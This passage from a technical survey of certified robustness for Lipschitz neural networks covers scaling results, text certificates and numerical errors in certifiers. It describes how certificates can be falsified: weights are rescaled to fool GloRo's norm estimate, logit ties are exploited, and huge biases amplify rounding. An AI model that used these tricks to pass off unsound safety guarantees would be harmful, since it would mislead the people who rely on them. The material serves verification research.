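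Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no Transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. CertViT and LipShiFT do use the same radius as the convolutional networks, but CertViT certifies few images at that radius and LipShiFT replaces attention. Brau and colleagues consider Lipschitz Transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

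### Attention as a gradient step

There are also designs for attention with a constant of 1. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, cite one by Xu and colleagues (2023) and another in an anonymous 2026 submission, but give no certified accuracies for them. Their own layer updates a token x, given a context of tokens y, by

x − η · (weighted average of Ay),

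where A is a learned matrix and the attention weights are proportional to exp(x·Ay).

The weighted average is the gradient of a convex function of x, and its Jacobian is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ay under the attention weights. The eigenvalues of this matrix lie between 0 and R², where R is the length of the longest Ay. By the same argument as for CPL layers, the layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in x for a fixed context of any length if η is at most 2/R².

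For the context 0, t and −t with A = 1, standard attention has a slope of 2t²/3 at x = 0 when the context is fixed. With η = 2/t², the new layer has a slope of 1 − 4/3 = −1/3 for every t. However, the layer can move a token by at most ηR = 2/R, so attention to long tokens has little effect.

Furuya and colleagues prove that Transformers built from these layers and CPL-type layers can approximate any scalar function on a bounded region that is 1-Lipschitz in the token and C-Lipschitz in the context, for any chosen C. The proof extends the maximum-and-minimum argument for residual networks. As in that argument, the Lipschitz bound applies only to the complete function, not to the first and last linear maps.

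The theorem measures changes in the context by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that tokens must move to turn one context into the other. Moving one of n tokens by δ counts as a change of δ/n. In a context of 1,000 tokens, moving one token by δ can therefore change the output of a function in this class by at most C·δ/1,000. This may be too little for text, where one word can reverse the meaning. Furuya and colleagues also note that the permitted step size depends on the maximum norm of the token vectors entering each layer, which is hard to estimate in practice.

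### What a certificate can mean for text

Unlike an image, a text cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. A certificate in embedding space proves that the output stays the same when the embeddings move by less than some distance. It covers a change of wording only if that distance reaches the embedding of another token.

The 145-million-parameter model with a bound of 10 is far from this. If every embedding moves by an RMS distance of r, its logits move by at most 10r in RMS. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the difference between two logits could change by up to √2 · √50,257 · 10r, or about 3,170r, so a margin of 5 would certify a distance of only 0.0016. Two unrelated embeddings of RMS 1 are about 1.4 apart, so the certificate would probably not cover even one replaced token.

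Insertions and deletions are harder still, because they shift all the text that follows. A more natural measure is the Levenshtein (edit) distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) computes a Lipschitz bound for this distance. Its method, LipsLev, works for classifiers that embed each character, apply convolutions with ReLU, sum the results over all positions and finish with a linear layer.

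Between layers, the text is a sequence of vectors, so LipsLev uses an extension of edit distance to such sequences. Deleting or inserting a vector adds its norm to the distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the norm of their difference. An inserted character then does not make the rest of the text count as changed, because the comparison can realign the two sequences. Shifts do not affect the final sum over positions, which cannot change by more than this extended edit distance.

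Each layer has a simple Lipschitz constant in this distance. For the embedding layer, it is the length of the longest embedding or the greatest distance between two embeddings, whichever is larger. For a convolution, it is at most the sum of the norms of the kernel matrices, one for each position in the kernel. Multiplying the layers' constants together, and then by the distance between two classes' weight vectors, gives a bound on how much one edit can change the difference between the two classes' logits. Dividing the actual difference by this bound and rounding down gives the certified number of edits. If the difference is 2.7 and the bound is 1, the certificate covers two edits.

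Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks with one convolutional layer, dividing each layer by its Lipschitz constant. For one edit, they could also compute the exact robust accuracy by trying every possible change. For two edits, they could only run an attack. For each dataset, the table uses the vector norm that certified the most texts at one edit.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust to 1 edit | Certified for 1 edit | Accuracy under attack, 2 edits | Certified for 2 edits |
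|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

On Fake-News, the certificates miss almost none of the robust texts, though this comparison used only 50 texts. On the other datasets, the share of texts certified at one edit is 23 to 36 percentage points below the share that is robust. In a larger test on 1,000 Fake-News texts, 88.9% were certified for one edit, 38.5% for four and 4.3% for ten. Certifying a Fake-News text took about 0.01 seconds, while trying every possible single edit took more than 16 minutes.

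The constraint also reduces clean accuracy considerably. On the SST-2 validation texts, unconstrained networks reached 86% to 89% but had no certificates, while constrained networks reached 63% to 67%. Always guessing the more common class would give 55.7%. Adding convolutional layers, up to four, lowered both clean and certified accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suspect that gradients shrink as they pass through the normalised layers, the same problem that led researchers to use orthogonal layers in image classifiers.

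LipsLev does not cover Transformers, because attention lacks a finite Lipschitz constant and because the tokeniser groups characters into tokens before they reach the network. Changing one character can change how a word is split into tokens, so a certificate in character edits would need a bound on how far this can move the sequence of embeddings.

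## Certified accuracy as models and datasets grow

Most published tests of Lipschitz certificates use the image datasets CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100), Tiny ImageNet (200) and ImageNet (1,000). The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified robust accuracy (CRA) at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues compiled these figures for their LipNeXt paper. None of the networks was trained on generated images.

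| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21M | 74.6% / 61.4% | 43.3% / 29.2% | – | – |
| CPL (2022) | 236M | 78.5% / 64.4% | 47.8% / 33.4% | – | – |
| LiResNet (2023) | 51M–83M | 81.0% / 69.8% | 53.0% / 40.2% | 40.9% / 26.2% | 45.6% / 35.0% |
| BRO (2025) | 68M–86M | 81.6% / 70.6% | 54.3% / 40.2% | 41.2% / 29.0% | 49.3% / 37.6% |
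| LipNeXt (2026) | 64M | 81.5% / 71.2% | 53.3% / 41.3% | 42.5% / 32.0% | – |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | 85.0% / 73.2% | 57.4% / 44.1% | 45.5% / 35.0% | – |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2B | – | – | – | 57.0% / 41.2% |

Clean accuracy and CRA rose together over these five years. Some of the latest gain comes from size alone. At about the same number of parameters, LipNeXt is 0.6 points ahead of BRO on CIFAR-10, and quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters adds another 2.0 points.

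The extra size does not help at every radius. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt network has a CRA of 43.3%, lower than the smaller one's 45.9%. An AOL network from 2022 beats both at that radius with 49.0%, although its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

### An early plateau

Before LipNeXt, adding parameters often improved certified accuracy only slightly. Araujo, Havens and colleagues introduced the SLL layer in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) and used it to train networks of four sizes. As the networks grew, CRA at 36/255 on Tiny ImageNet rose from 19.5% to 22.3%, 23.0% and 23.2%. The largest had 1.1 billion parameters, yet a Sandwich network with 39 million reached 24.7%.

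These SLL figures predate a correction to the layer's code. On CIFAR-10, the correction lowered the largest network's CRA from 65.8% to about 64.7%, so the true plateau on Tiny ImageNet may be slightly lower too.

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that it is hard to add capacity under a Lipschitz constraint, and that the leading networks of the time underfitted their training data more than they overfitted it. They added large orthogonal dense layers to the end of a convolutional network and generated images to its training data, which together raised the best deterministic certified robust accuracy (CRA) by up to 8.5 percentage points.

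### LipNeXt at up to two billion parameters

LipNeXt uses an optimiser that keeps its matrices orthogonal, and it replaces convolutions with shifts, which makes large networks practical to train. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of size by training it on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and certifying at radius 1. Each row of the table compares two networks with the same number of parameters.

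| Parameters | CRA, 32 layers (width) | CRA, width 2,048 (layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 64M | 22.9% (1,024) | 22.4% (8) |
| 128M | 24.5% (1,456) | 24.7% (16) |
| 256M | 26.2% (2,048) | 26.2% (32) |
| 512M | 28.2% (2,896) | 26.9% (64) |
| 1B | 30.0% (4,096) | 26.8% (128) |

Each doubling of the parameter count by widening the network raises CRA by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Doubling it by adding layers raises CRA by 2.3 points at first, then by 1.5 and 0.7, and gives no gain beyond 64 layers.

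The result at 128 layers, the end of the depth series, is uncertain, however. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues varied depth and width while keeping the size at a billion parameters. They report a CRA of 28.9% there for the network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048, instead of 26.8%, and do not explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, CRA was still rising with depth at 128 layers. The best network in the billion-parameter experiment had 32 layers and scored only 1.4 points higher than the worst, which had 8.

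The proven bound is 1 for all these networks, so adding layers cannot weaken the certificate by raising the bound. Extra layers could still lower the true Lipschitz constant, which would leave the bound looser, or they could make the networks harder to train. Accuracy under attack would help distinguish these explanations, but Hu and colleagues do not report it.

On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, separate networks were trained for the two test radii, each with a training target of 1.5 times its test radius. The two-billion-parameter network for radius 36/255 reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified robust accuracy (CRA). The one for radius 1 reached 41.0% and 22.4%. Doubling the size from one billion parameters added 0.9 percentage points of CRA at the smaller radius and 1.3 at the larger. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison at radius 1 was 14.2% CRA, from a LiResNet with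 51 million parameters.

The developers measured these scores themselves. Brau and colleagues also raise a question about LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic, which could keep its Lipschitz constant from being exactly 1.

### Certified accuracy against accuracy under attack

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its CRA and its accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit because a better attack might fool the network on more images. A tighter certificate could raise CRA by at most the gap between the two.

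Araujo and colleagues measured both for SLL networks of four sizes on CIFAR-10. The table uses their corrected certificates, and the attack is AutoAttack.

| SLL network | Layers | Attacked / certified at 36/255 | Gap in points | Attacked / certified at 1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 41M | 27 | 68.1% / 62.7% | 5.4 | 35.0% / 20.4% | 14.6 |
| Medium, 78M | 40 | 69.1% / 63.6% | 5.5 | 37.0% / 21.0% | 16.0 |
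| Large, 118M | 105 | 69.8% / 64.1% | 5.7 | 37.9% / 21.3% | 16.6 |
| X-Large, 236M | 135 | 70.3% / 64.6% | 5.7 | 39.4% / 21.5% | 17.9 |

The gap hardly changes with network size at radius 36/255 but widens by 3.3 points at radius 1. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where the gap at radius 36/255 is 6.0 points for the smallest network and 6.2 for the largest, while at radius 1 it is 9.8 points for the smallest and 11.3 for the largest.

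The gap can also be expressed as a ratio of radii. In the small network, an attack at 72/255 leaves 62.5% accuracy, almost the same as the certificate guarantees at 36/255. The attack therefore needs about twice the certified radius to bring accuracy down to the certified level. For the largest network, interpolating between radii gives a factor of about 2.15, so 108 additional layers raised the factor by roughly 10%. If each of those layers had made the bound 1% looser, the factor would have nearly tripled.

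The looseness of the bound probably accounts for only part of the factor of two. In three kinds of 1-Lipschitz network, including SLL, Losch and colleagues found slopes steep enough to show that the bound was less than 1.3 times the network's maximum slope. The rest can come from networks being less steep near the test images than at their steepest point, and from perturbations that the attack missed.

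With the certificates first published for these networks, the gap at radius 1 seemed to narrow rather than widen as the networks grew, from 14.6 points to 12.1, because CRA appeared to rise from 20.4% to 27.3%. After the correction, CRA rose only to 21.5%. Araujo and colleagues may have attacked the uncorrected networks, so the gaps in the table are approximate. The differences they quote in their text better fit a set of networks trained for a smaller margin, where the gap at radius 1 also widens, from 19.7 to 23.1 points.

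Tightness depends on the loss as well as on size. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) trained networks on different fractions of CIFAR-10 and found that the gap between certified and attacked accuracy depended on the temperature in the loss.

### What holds certified accuracy down

A low CRA can mean that the certificate is loose, that the decision boundary really is close to the images, or that the network underfits its training data. It can also mean that the network fits the training images robustly but fails on new ones.

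When a certificate is loose, the certified radius is much smaller than the smallest perturbation found to fool the network. In the ordinary MNIST network of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the perturbations that fooled it had a median size of 0.97, about 80 times the median certified radius.

If an attack succeeds, the decision boundary is certainly close to the input. From the SLL figures for the largest network, we can divide 100 CIFAR-10 test images by outcome.

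| Outcome | At 36/255 | At radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any perturbation | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| Correct, but fooled by the attack | 2.9 | 33.8 |
| Neither fooled nor certified | 5.7 | 17.9 |
| Certified | 64.6 | 21.5 |

At radius 36/255, a perfect certificate would raise certified accuracy by at most 5.7 points. Most of the uncertified images at that radius are ones the network misclassifies even without a perturbation. At radius 1, the largest group is correctly classified images that lie less than 1 from the decision boundary.

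Accuracy on the training images shows whether such errors come from underfitting. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network with CPL layers on CIFAR-10. Its CRA was 93% on the training images and 62% on the test images. A network of dense AOL layers, trained without data augmentation and with a larger target margin, reached almost perfect CRA on the training images even at radius 1. It needed 3,000 passes through the data, but it had enough capacity to fit the 50,000 images.

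They also checked whether 1-Lipschitz layers prevent a network from generalising. They trained one architecture with a loss that divides the class scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. With t = 0, the network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and no CRA. With t = 0.1, it reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% CRA. The same layers can therefore generalise about as well as an ordinary convolutional network when they aren't trained for robustness.

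The diagnosis of underfitting by Hu, Leino and colleagues may still hold despite this result, because a network that can fit CIFAR-10 after 3,000 epochs may still underfit in a normal training run or on a dataset with more classes. Underfitting would explain the steady gains from width on ImageNet, but confirming it would require measuring CRA on the training images.

### Why robust classification needs more data

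Prach and Lampert prove that robust classification can require vastly more data than ordinary classification. In their example, each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label of +1 or −1 to every combination. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number.

An ordinary classifier can always be correct by reading the sign of the last coordinate, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a tiny perturbation. A robust classifier must therefore learn the rule itself. Because the rule is arbitrary, the classifier can only guess on combinations that were not in the training data. When d = 23, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Robust accuracy is then below 51% on average for any learning method, although a perfectly robust classifier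 exists.

CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered from most to least variation across the images. They then trained on only selected components.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
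| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The directions in the second row are almost invisible but enough for 85% accuracy. A robust network can't rely on them, because a small perturbation can overwrite them. It has to use the larger variations, which are harder to generalise from. On the first 16 components alone, the 1-Lipschitz network could reach 97% CRA on the training images, but only 31% on the test images.

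To measure the effect of dataset size, Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets so that each run took the same computation. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of CRA. Longer training on a fixed set helped much less, and the gains leveled off. With long enough training, dense and convolutional networks performed similarly, so the built-in assumptions of convolutions seem to help little with robust classification.

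One proposed explanation for the logarithmic growth is that a prediction depends mainly on the few nearest training images. The chance that the n-th image is among them would then be proportional to 1/n, and these chances add up to roughly ln n. The growth can't continue indefinitely because certified robust accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and on MNIST the growth had already slowed.

### Generated images and robust overfitting

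CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers have used diffusion models to generate more. According to Brau and colleagues, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) found that certified accuracy rose steadily with the number of generated images.

In the LipNeXt comparison, generated images raised certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 78.3% for BRO, from 69.8% to 78.1% for the 83-million-parameter LiResNet, and from 73.2% to 79.2% for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. On ImageNet, which has far more real images, BRO gained 3.1 points.

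A million generated images make the CIFAR-10 training set about 21 times larger, which is more than four doublings. CRA rose by only 6 to 8 points, whereas a gain of 5 points per doubling would have raised it by more than 20. Prach and Lampert found that generated images help less if the network does not grow too, and they suspect that the images are also of lower quality. Generated images also carry information from outside CIFAR-10. Hu, Leino and colleagues, for example, filtered their million images with a model trained on 940 million images.

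Larger networks also depend more on extra data. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further on the original CIFAR data, clean accuracy kept rising but CRA fell. This is called robust overfitting, where the network's guarantees on its training images stop carrying over to new ones. With generated images, doubling LipNeXt to 512 million parameters raised CRA again, from 79.2% to 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.2% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100. At a radius of 108/255, the same doubling added less than a percentage point on both datasets.

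### Randomised smoothing and adversarial training

Other defences reach higher certified accuracy but give weaker guarantees. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini et al., 2022) reported that randomised smoothing with pretrained models certified 71% of tested ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Those certificates also hold at the smaller radius of 36/255, where the largest LipNeXt network certifies 41.2%. The smoothed classifier benefited from models pretrained for other purposes, which a Lipschitz network can't use without losing its bound.

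However, smoothing estimates its certificate by sampling. According to Hu and colleagues, existing methods typically keep the probability of a false certificate below 0.1% and need thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image. As a result, most evaluations use no more than 1,000 test images.

An image needs more passes the closer it is to the threshold for certification. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a certificate at radius 1 requires the network to choose the same class for at least 97.7% of noisy copies. About 1,200 copies are typically enough to establish this with 99.9% confidence if the true share is 99%, but about 27,000 are needed if it is 98%.

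A global Lipschitz certificate needs only one forward pass per image. Araujo and colleagues ran their largest SLL network on the whole Tiny ImageNet validation set in 8 seconds on four GPUs. A method that computes a local bound for each image took 41 minutes. At the SLL network's speed, randomized smoothing with 10,000 passes per image would take about 22 hours.

More data may also help smoothing more than it helps 1-Lipschitz networks. In Prach and Lampert's experiments at radius 36/255, the estimated CRA of a smoothed classifier kept improving as they added generated images, while the gains of 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size diminished. Their smoothing figures are not certificates, because they are estimated from 1,000 noisy copies of each image without correcting for sampling error.

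Adversarial training gives no guarantee of robustness, but the trained network classifies an image in only one pass. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, reported about 85% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 128/255. The best LipNeXt network has a CRA of 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255. The difference includes any robustness of the LipNeXt network that its Lipschitz bound does not certify, and any weakness of the adversarially trained network that the attack missed.

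Brau and colleagues give a more recent figure of 74% for adversarial training, but it is for ℓ∞ perturbations and cannot be compared with these ℓ2 results. Training used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A scaling law fitted in the same work predicts a plateau at about 90%, which would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations to reach. Networks without a proven bound therefore also improve slowly with scale.

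### Two readings of the record

Hu and colleagues conclude from these results that certification can now follow the same scaling trends as the rest of deep learning. Their width experiments support this, since CRA rose by a similar amount with each doubling from 64 million to a billion parameters, and clean accuracy rose too. The SLL measurements also show that a network can become five times as deep without loosening its certificate much at the usual radius.

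But CRA rises slowly with model size. At 1.8 points per doubling, going from 30% to 50% on the 400 ImageNet classes would take about 11 more doublings, to roughly two trillion parameters, if the trend held that long. On the full dataset, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt classifies 57% of unperturbed images correctly, while ordinary classifiers exceed 80%.

A BRO network with 86 million parameters, trained with generated images, reaches 40.7% CRA on ImageNet, within half a point of LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks without generated images and left training on large image-text datasets to future work. Since extra data helped the smaller networks so much, LipNeXt may be able to improve on its published ImageNet results at its present size.

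## Errors in computing the certificate

The √2 formula is proved for exact real arithmetic, but the program that computes the Lipschitz bound and the one that runs the network both use finite precision. A certificate can be false if the first program underestimates a norm or has a bug, or if rounding changes the network's outputs.

### Norms that come out too low

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early inflates every certified radius. The effect can be large when the two largest singular values are close, as in the matrix diag(1, 0.95), whose norm is 1. A starting vector with equal components gives the following estimates. The last column shows the result of using the same estimate for each of 50 identical layers without activations.

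| Rounds of power iteration | Estimated norm | Claimed radius ÷ correct radius, 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.975 | 3.49 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 0.9992 | 1.04 |

All 50 layers stretch the same direction most, so their product bound is exact and has no slack to offset the error. Waiting until the estimate stops changing is also unsafe, because the sixth round raises it by only 0.002 and still leaves it 0.011 too low.

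Gram iteration gives an upper bound on a layer's spectral norm, so its error makes the certified radius too small and the certificate stays valid. For example, replacing diag(1, 0.95), whose spectral norm is 1, by its Gram matrix five times gives a bound of 1.0006. If all 50 layers of a network have this error, the certified radius is about 3% too small.

The same error affects CPL layers, which rely on an estimated norm to be 1-Lipschitz. If the estimate is 0.987 times the true norm, the lowest eigenvalue of the layer's Jacobian can reach 1 − 2/0.987², or about −1.05, instead of −1, so a 1.3% underestimate can raise the layer's Lipschitz constant by about 5%.

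### Faults in GloRo's reference code

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three faults in the reference code for GloRo, the training method that adds a "not certified" class.

One error is in the power iteration, where the code adds 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for ordinary weights but not for very small ones. For a layer with the single weight 10⁻⁵, one round multiplies the vector by 10⁻¹⁰, so the rescaled vector has length 0.09 instead of 1, and it keeps shrinking in later rounds. The code computes a norm of 9.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low.

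To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The changes cancel, so the network still computes the same function, but the code's estimate for the shrunken layer becomes far too small. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, the code reported a CRA of 98.42%. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

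The code also mishandles ties. When it looks for the strongest rival to the predicted class, it should exclude only that class, but it excludes every class whose logit equals the highest one. If all logits are equal, no rival remains and the code certifies the prediction at any radius, although the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

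The remaining fault comes from rounding. The code computes a Lipschitz constant of zero for a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, so it certifies every input. Weights of that size are the smallest that the usual 32-bit format stores at full precision.

These faults matter most when an attacker supplies the network or chooses its inputs. Normally trained networks are unlikely to have such small weights, and exact ties between logits are rare.

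### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks code against a specification. Their specification requires that whenever the program certifies an output, no input within the stated radius gets a different class. The proof assumes a few standard facts about norms, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The program bounds each layer's norm by Gram iteration in exact fractions. The fractions would grow longer with every matrix product, so the program cuts each entry to 16 decimal places and adds an upper bound on the resulting error to the norm. It computes and stores these bounds once per network. It then compares each output's margins with the stored bounds, which takes about 8 milliseconds.

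| Network | Hidden neurons | Time to compute the bounds | Radius | CRA | Difference from GloRo's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 0.3 | 95.40% | −0.01 points |
| Fashion MNIST | 1,664 | 20 minutes | 0.25 | 79.54% | −0.03 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 19 hours | 0.141 | 35.95% | −0.22 points |

The small differences in the last column suggest that GloRo's code was nearly right for these normally trained networks. The CIFAR-10 network has the most weights, about 1.8 million, which is roughly a thousandth as many as the largest LipNeXt network has. The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks without biases, and its proof assumes that the network itself computes in real arithmetic.

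### False certificates from rounding

Real networks run in floating point, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant binary digits. The 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 digits, so each operation can be wrong by up to one part in 2²⁴, or about 17 million. A network with this rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, float32 numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart. A program that adds a million to a small negative x and then subtracts it again returns only multiples of 1/16, so its output can jump by 1/16 when x changes by a billionth.

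*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that a loose Lipschitz bound does not always leave enough slack to absorb such jumps. Murray attacked the three networks in the table above, using the verified certifier's bounds. His search first crossed the decision boundary with an ordinary attack, then looked along a line for a certified point with a differently classified point inside its certified radius. He collected 30 such pairs for each network in each of three formats.

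| Format | Significant binary digits | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| float32 | 24 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 11 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

The float32 radii are at least 70,000 times smaller than 36/255. Murray searched at the standard radii for ordinary 8-bit images that would refute the certificates of test images, and found none for these float32 networks.

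Murray then amplified the rounding by adding a bias of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and biases never affect a Lipschitz constant. In float32, the large numbers leave rounding errors about a million times bigger than before. The altered MNIST network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 of its 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, he found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. He found 204 false certificates for the altered Fashion MNIST network and 370 for the altered CIFAR-10 network, and a better search might find more.

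Murray also reviews earlier attacks of this kind. Jia and Rinard (2021) showed that rounding causes false certificates in exact verifiers, whose results leave no margin for error. Jin and colleagues (2024) found adversarial examples inside radii that rounding in the certifier's calculation had inflated. Szász and colleagues (2025) gave networks hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular summation order or precision, so the same weights can be safe on one machine and unsafe on another.

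### The corrected condition

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Suppose the program predicts class c, and K_cj bounds the Lipschitz constant of F_c − F_j. The prediction is stable within radius ε if, for every rival j,

F_c(x) − F_j(x) > K_cj·ε + E_centre + E_ball.

The logits on the left are those the program computes. E_centre bounds how much rounding can change the margin at x, and E_ball bounds the change at every input within ε of x. Both are necessary because the Lipschitz argument holds only in real arithmetic, so the proof has to go from the computed margin to the exact one at x, then from the exact margin to the computed one at the perturbed input. A further check rules out overflow.

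To find these allowances, Murray follows the error from layer to layer. Let D be a limit on the error entering a layer and r a limit on the length of its exact input. Leaving out small terms for biases and very small numbers, the error after a ReLU layer is at most

(‖W‖₂ + κ‖|W|‖₂) · D + κ‖|W|‖₂ · r, with κ ≈ (n + 1)u.

Here n is the number of inputs to the layer and u is the largest relative rounding error, which is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. It appears because rounding errors depend on the sizes of the individual products, even when those products nearly cancel in the sum.

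For a random orthogonal matrix of width n, ‖W‖₂ is 1 but ‖|W|‖₂ is about 0.8√n, so each layer adds an error of at most about 0.8·n^1.5·u·r. Doubling the width multiplies this bound by about 2.8. With float32 and no biases, the bound on the total error, as a fraction of the input's norm, is as follows:

| Width | 8 layers | 32 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.16% | 0.63% | 1.3% |
| 1,024 | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10% |
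| 2,048 | 3.6% | 15% | 33% |

In float64, all these values are about 500 million times smaller. In float16, even eight layers of width 256 give a limit of 2,900 times the input's length, which is too large to be useful. Norms above 1 would make the error grow faster with depth, because each layer would also amplify the errors of earlier ones.

Murray tested the condition on dense float32 networks. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements with 28 features. The last column uses a float64 run of the same network to measure part of the error instead of assuming its worst-case value.

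| Network | Radius | CRA ignoring rounding | Corrected CRA | Corrected, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but loses far less, because its inputs are shorter relative to the radius. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input, while K_cj·ε grows with the radius. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 29, or about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the allowance for CIFAR-10 is 1.09 times K_cj·ε, so it roughly doubles the margin that a certificate requires. For images of 224 × 224 pixels with similar brightness, the length would be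 about 1,450 times the usual radius.

On HIGGS, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 units also increased the loss in the certified share from 0.4 to 5.9 points. With measurements, the loss was at most 1.4 points.

Most of the CIFAR-10 loss probably comes from an overly conservative error limit, since Murray's search found float32 counterexamples only at radii up to 2 × 10⁻⁶. His certifier rejects every false certificate his searches found, but it certifies nothing at the standard radii for the networks with huge biases.

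The Python certifier is much faster than the Dafny program, taking 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. It runs Gram iteration in float64 and keeps a running upper bound on the rounding error. Murray checked the mathematics in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier's code has no formal proof.

### LipNeXt in low precision

Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 8 significant binary digits. Their method restores exact orthogonality once per epoch, but rounding a matrix to bfloat16 disturbs it. For a large random orthogonal matrix, rounding raises the norm from 1 to about 1.002. A LipNeXt network with 32 blocks multiplies by 64 orthogonal matrices, so the same increase in each would raise its product bound from 1 to about 1.15. Certifying a radius of 36/255 would then require a margin of 0.23 instead of 0.20.

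This error is easy to correct. A developer can take the matrices exactly as the deployed program uses them, bound their norms from above with Gram iteration in float64, and divide every radius by the product of those bounds. Hu and colleagues report neither such norms nor the numerical format in which they computed their certificates, so Brau and colleagues' doubt about whether LipNeXt's constant is exactly 1 remains unresolved.

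Rounding the activations is harder to account for. Storing a number in bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%, so a vector with the norm of a typical CIFAR-10 image can move by up to 0.11. Each rounding can therefore change a margin by up to 0.16, and the network rounds its activations at least 64 times. The typical change should be much smaller, because the errors usually point in unrelated directions rather than adding up, but a certificate has to cover the worst case.

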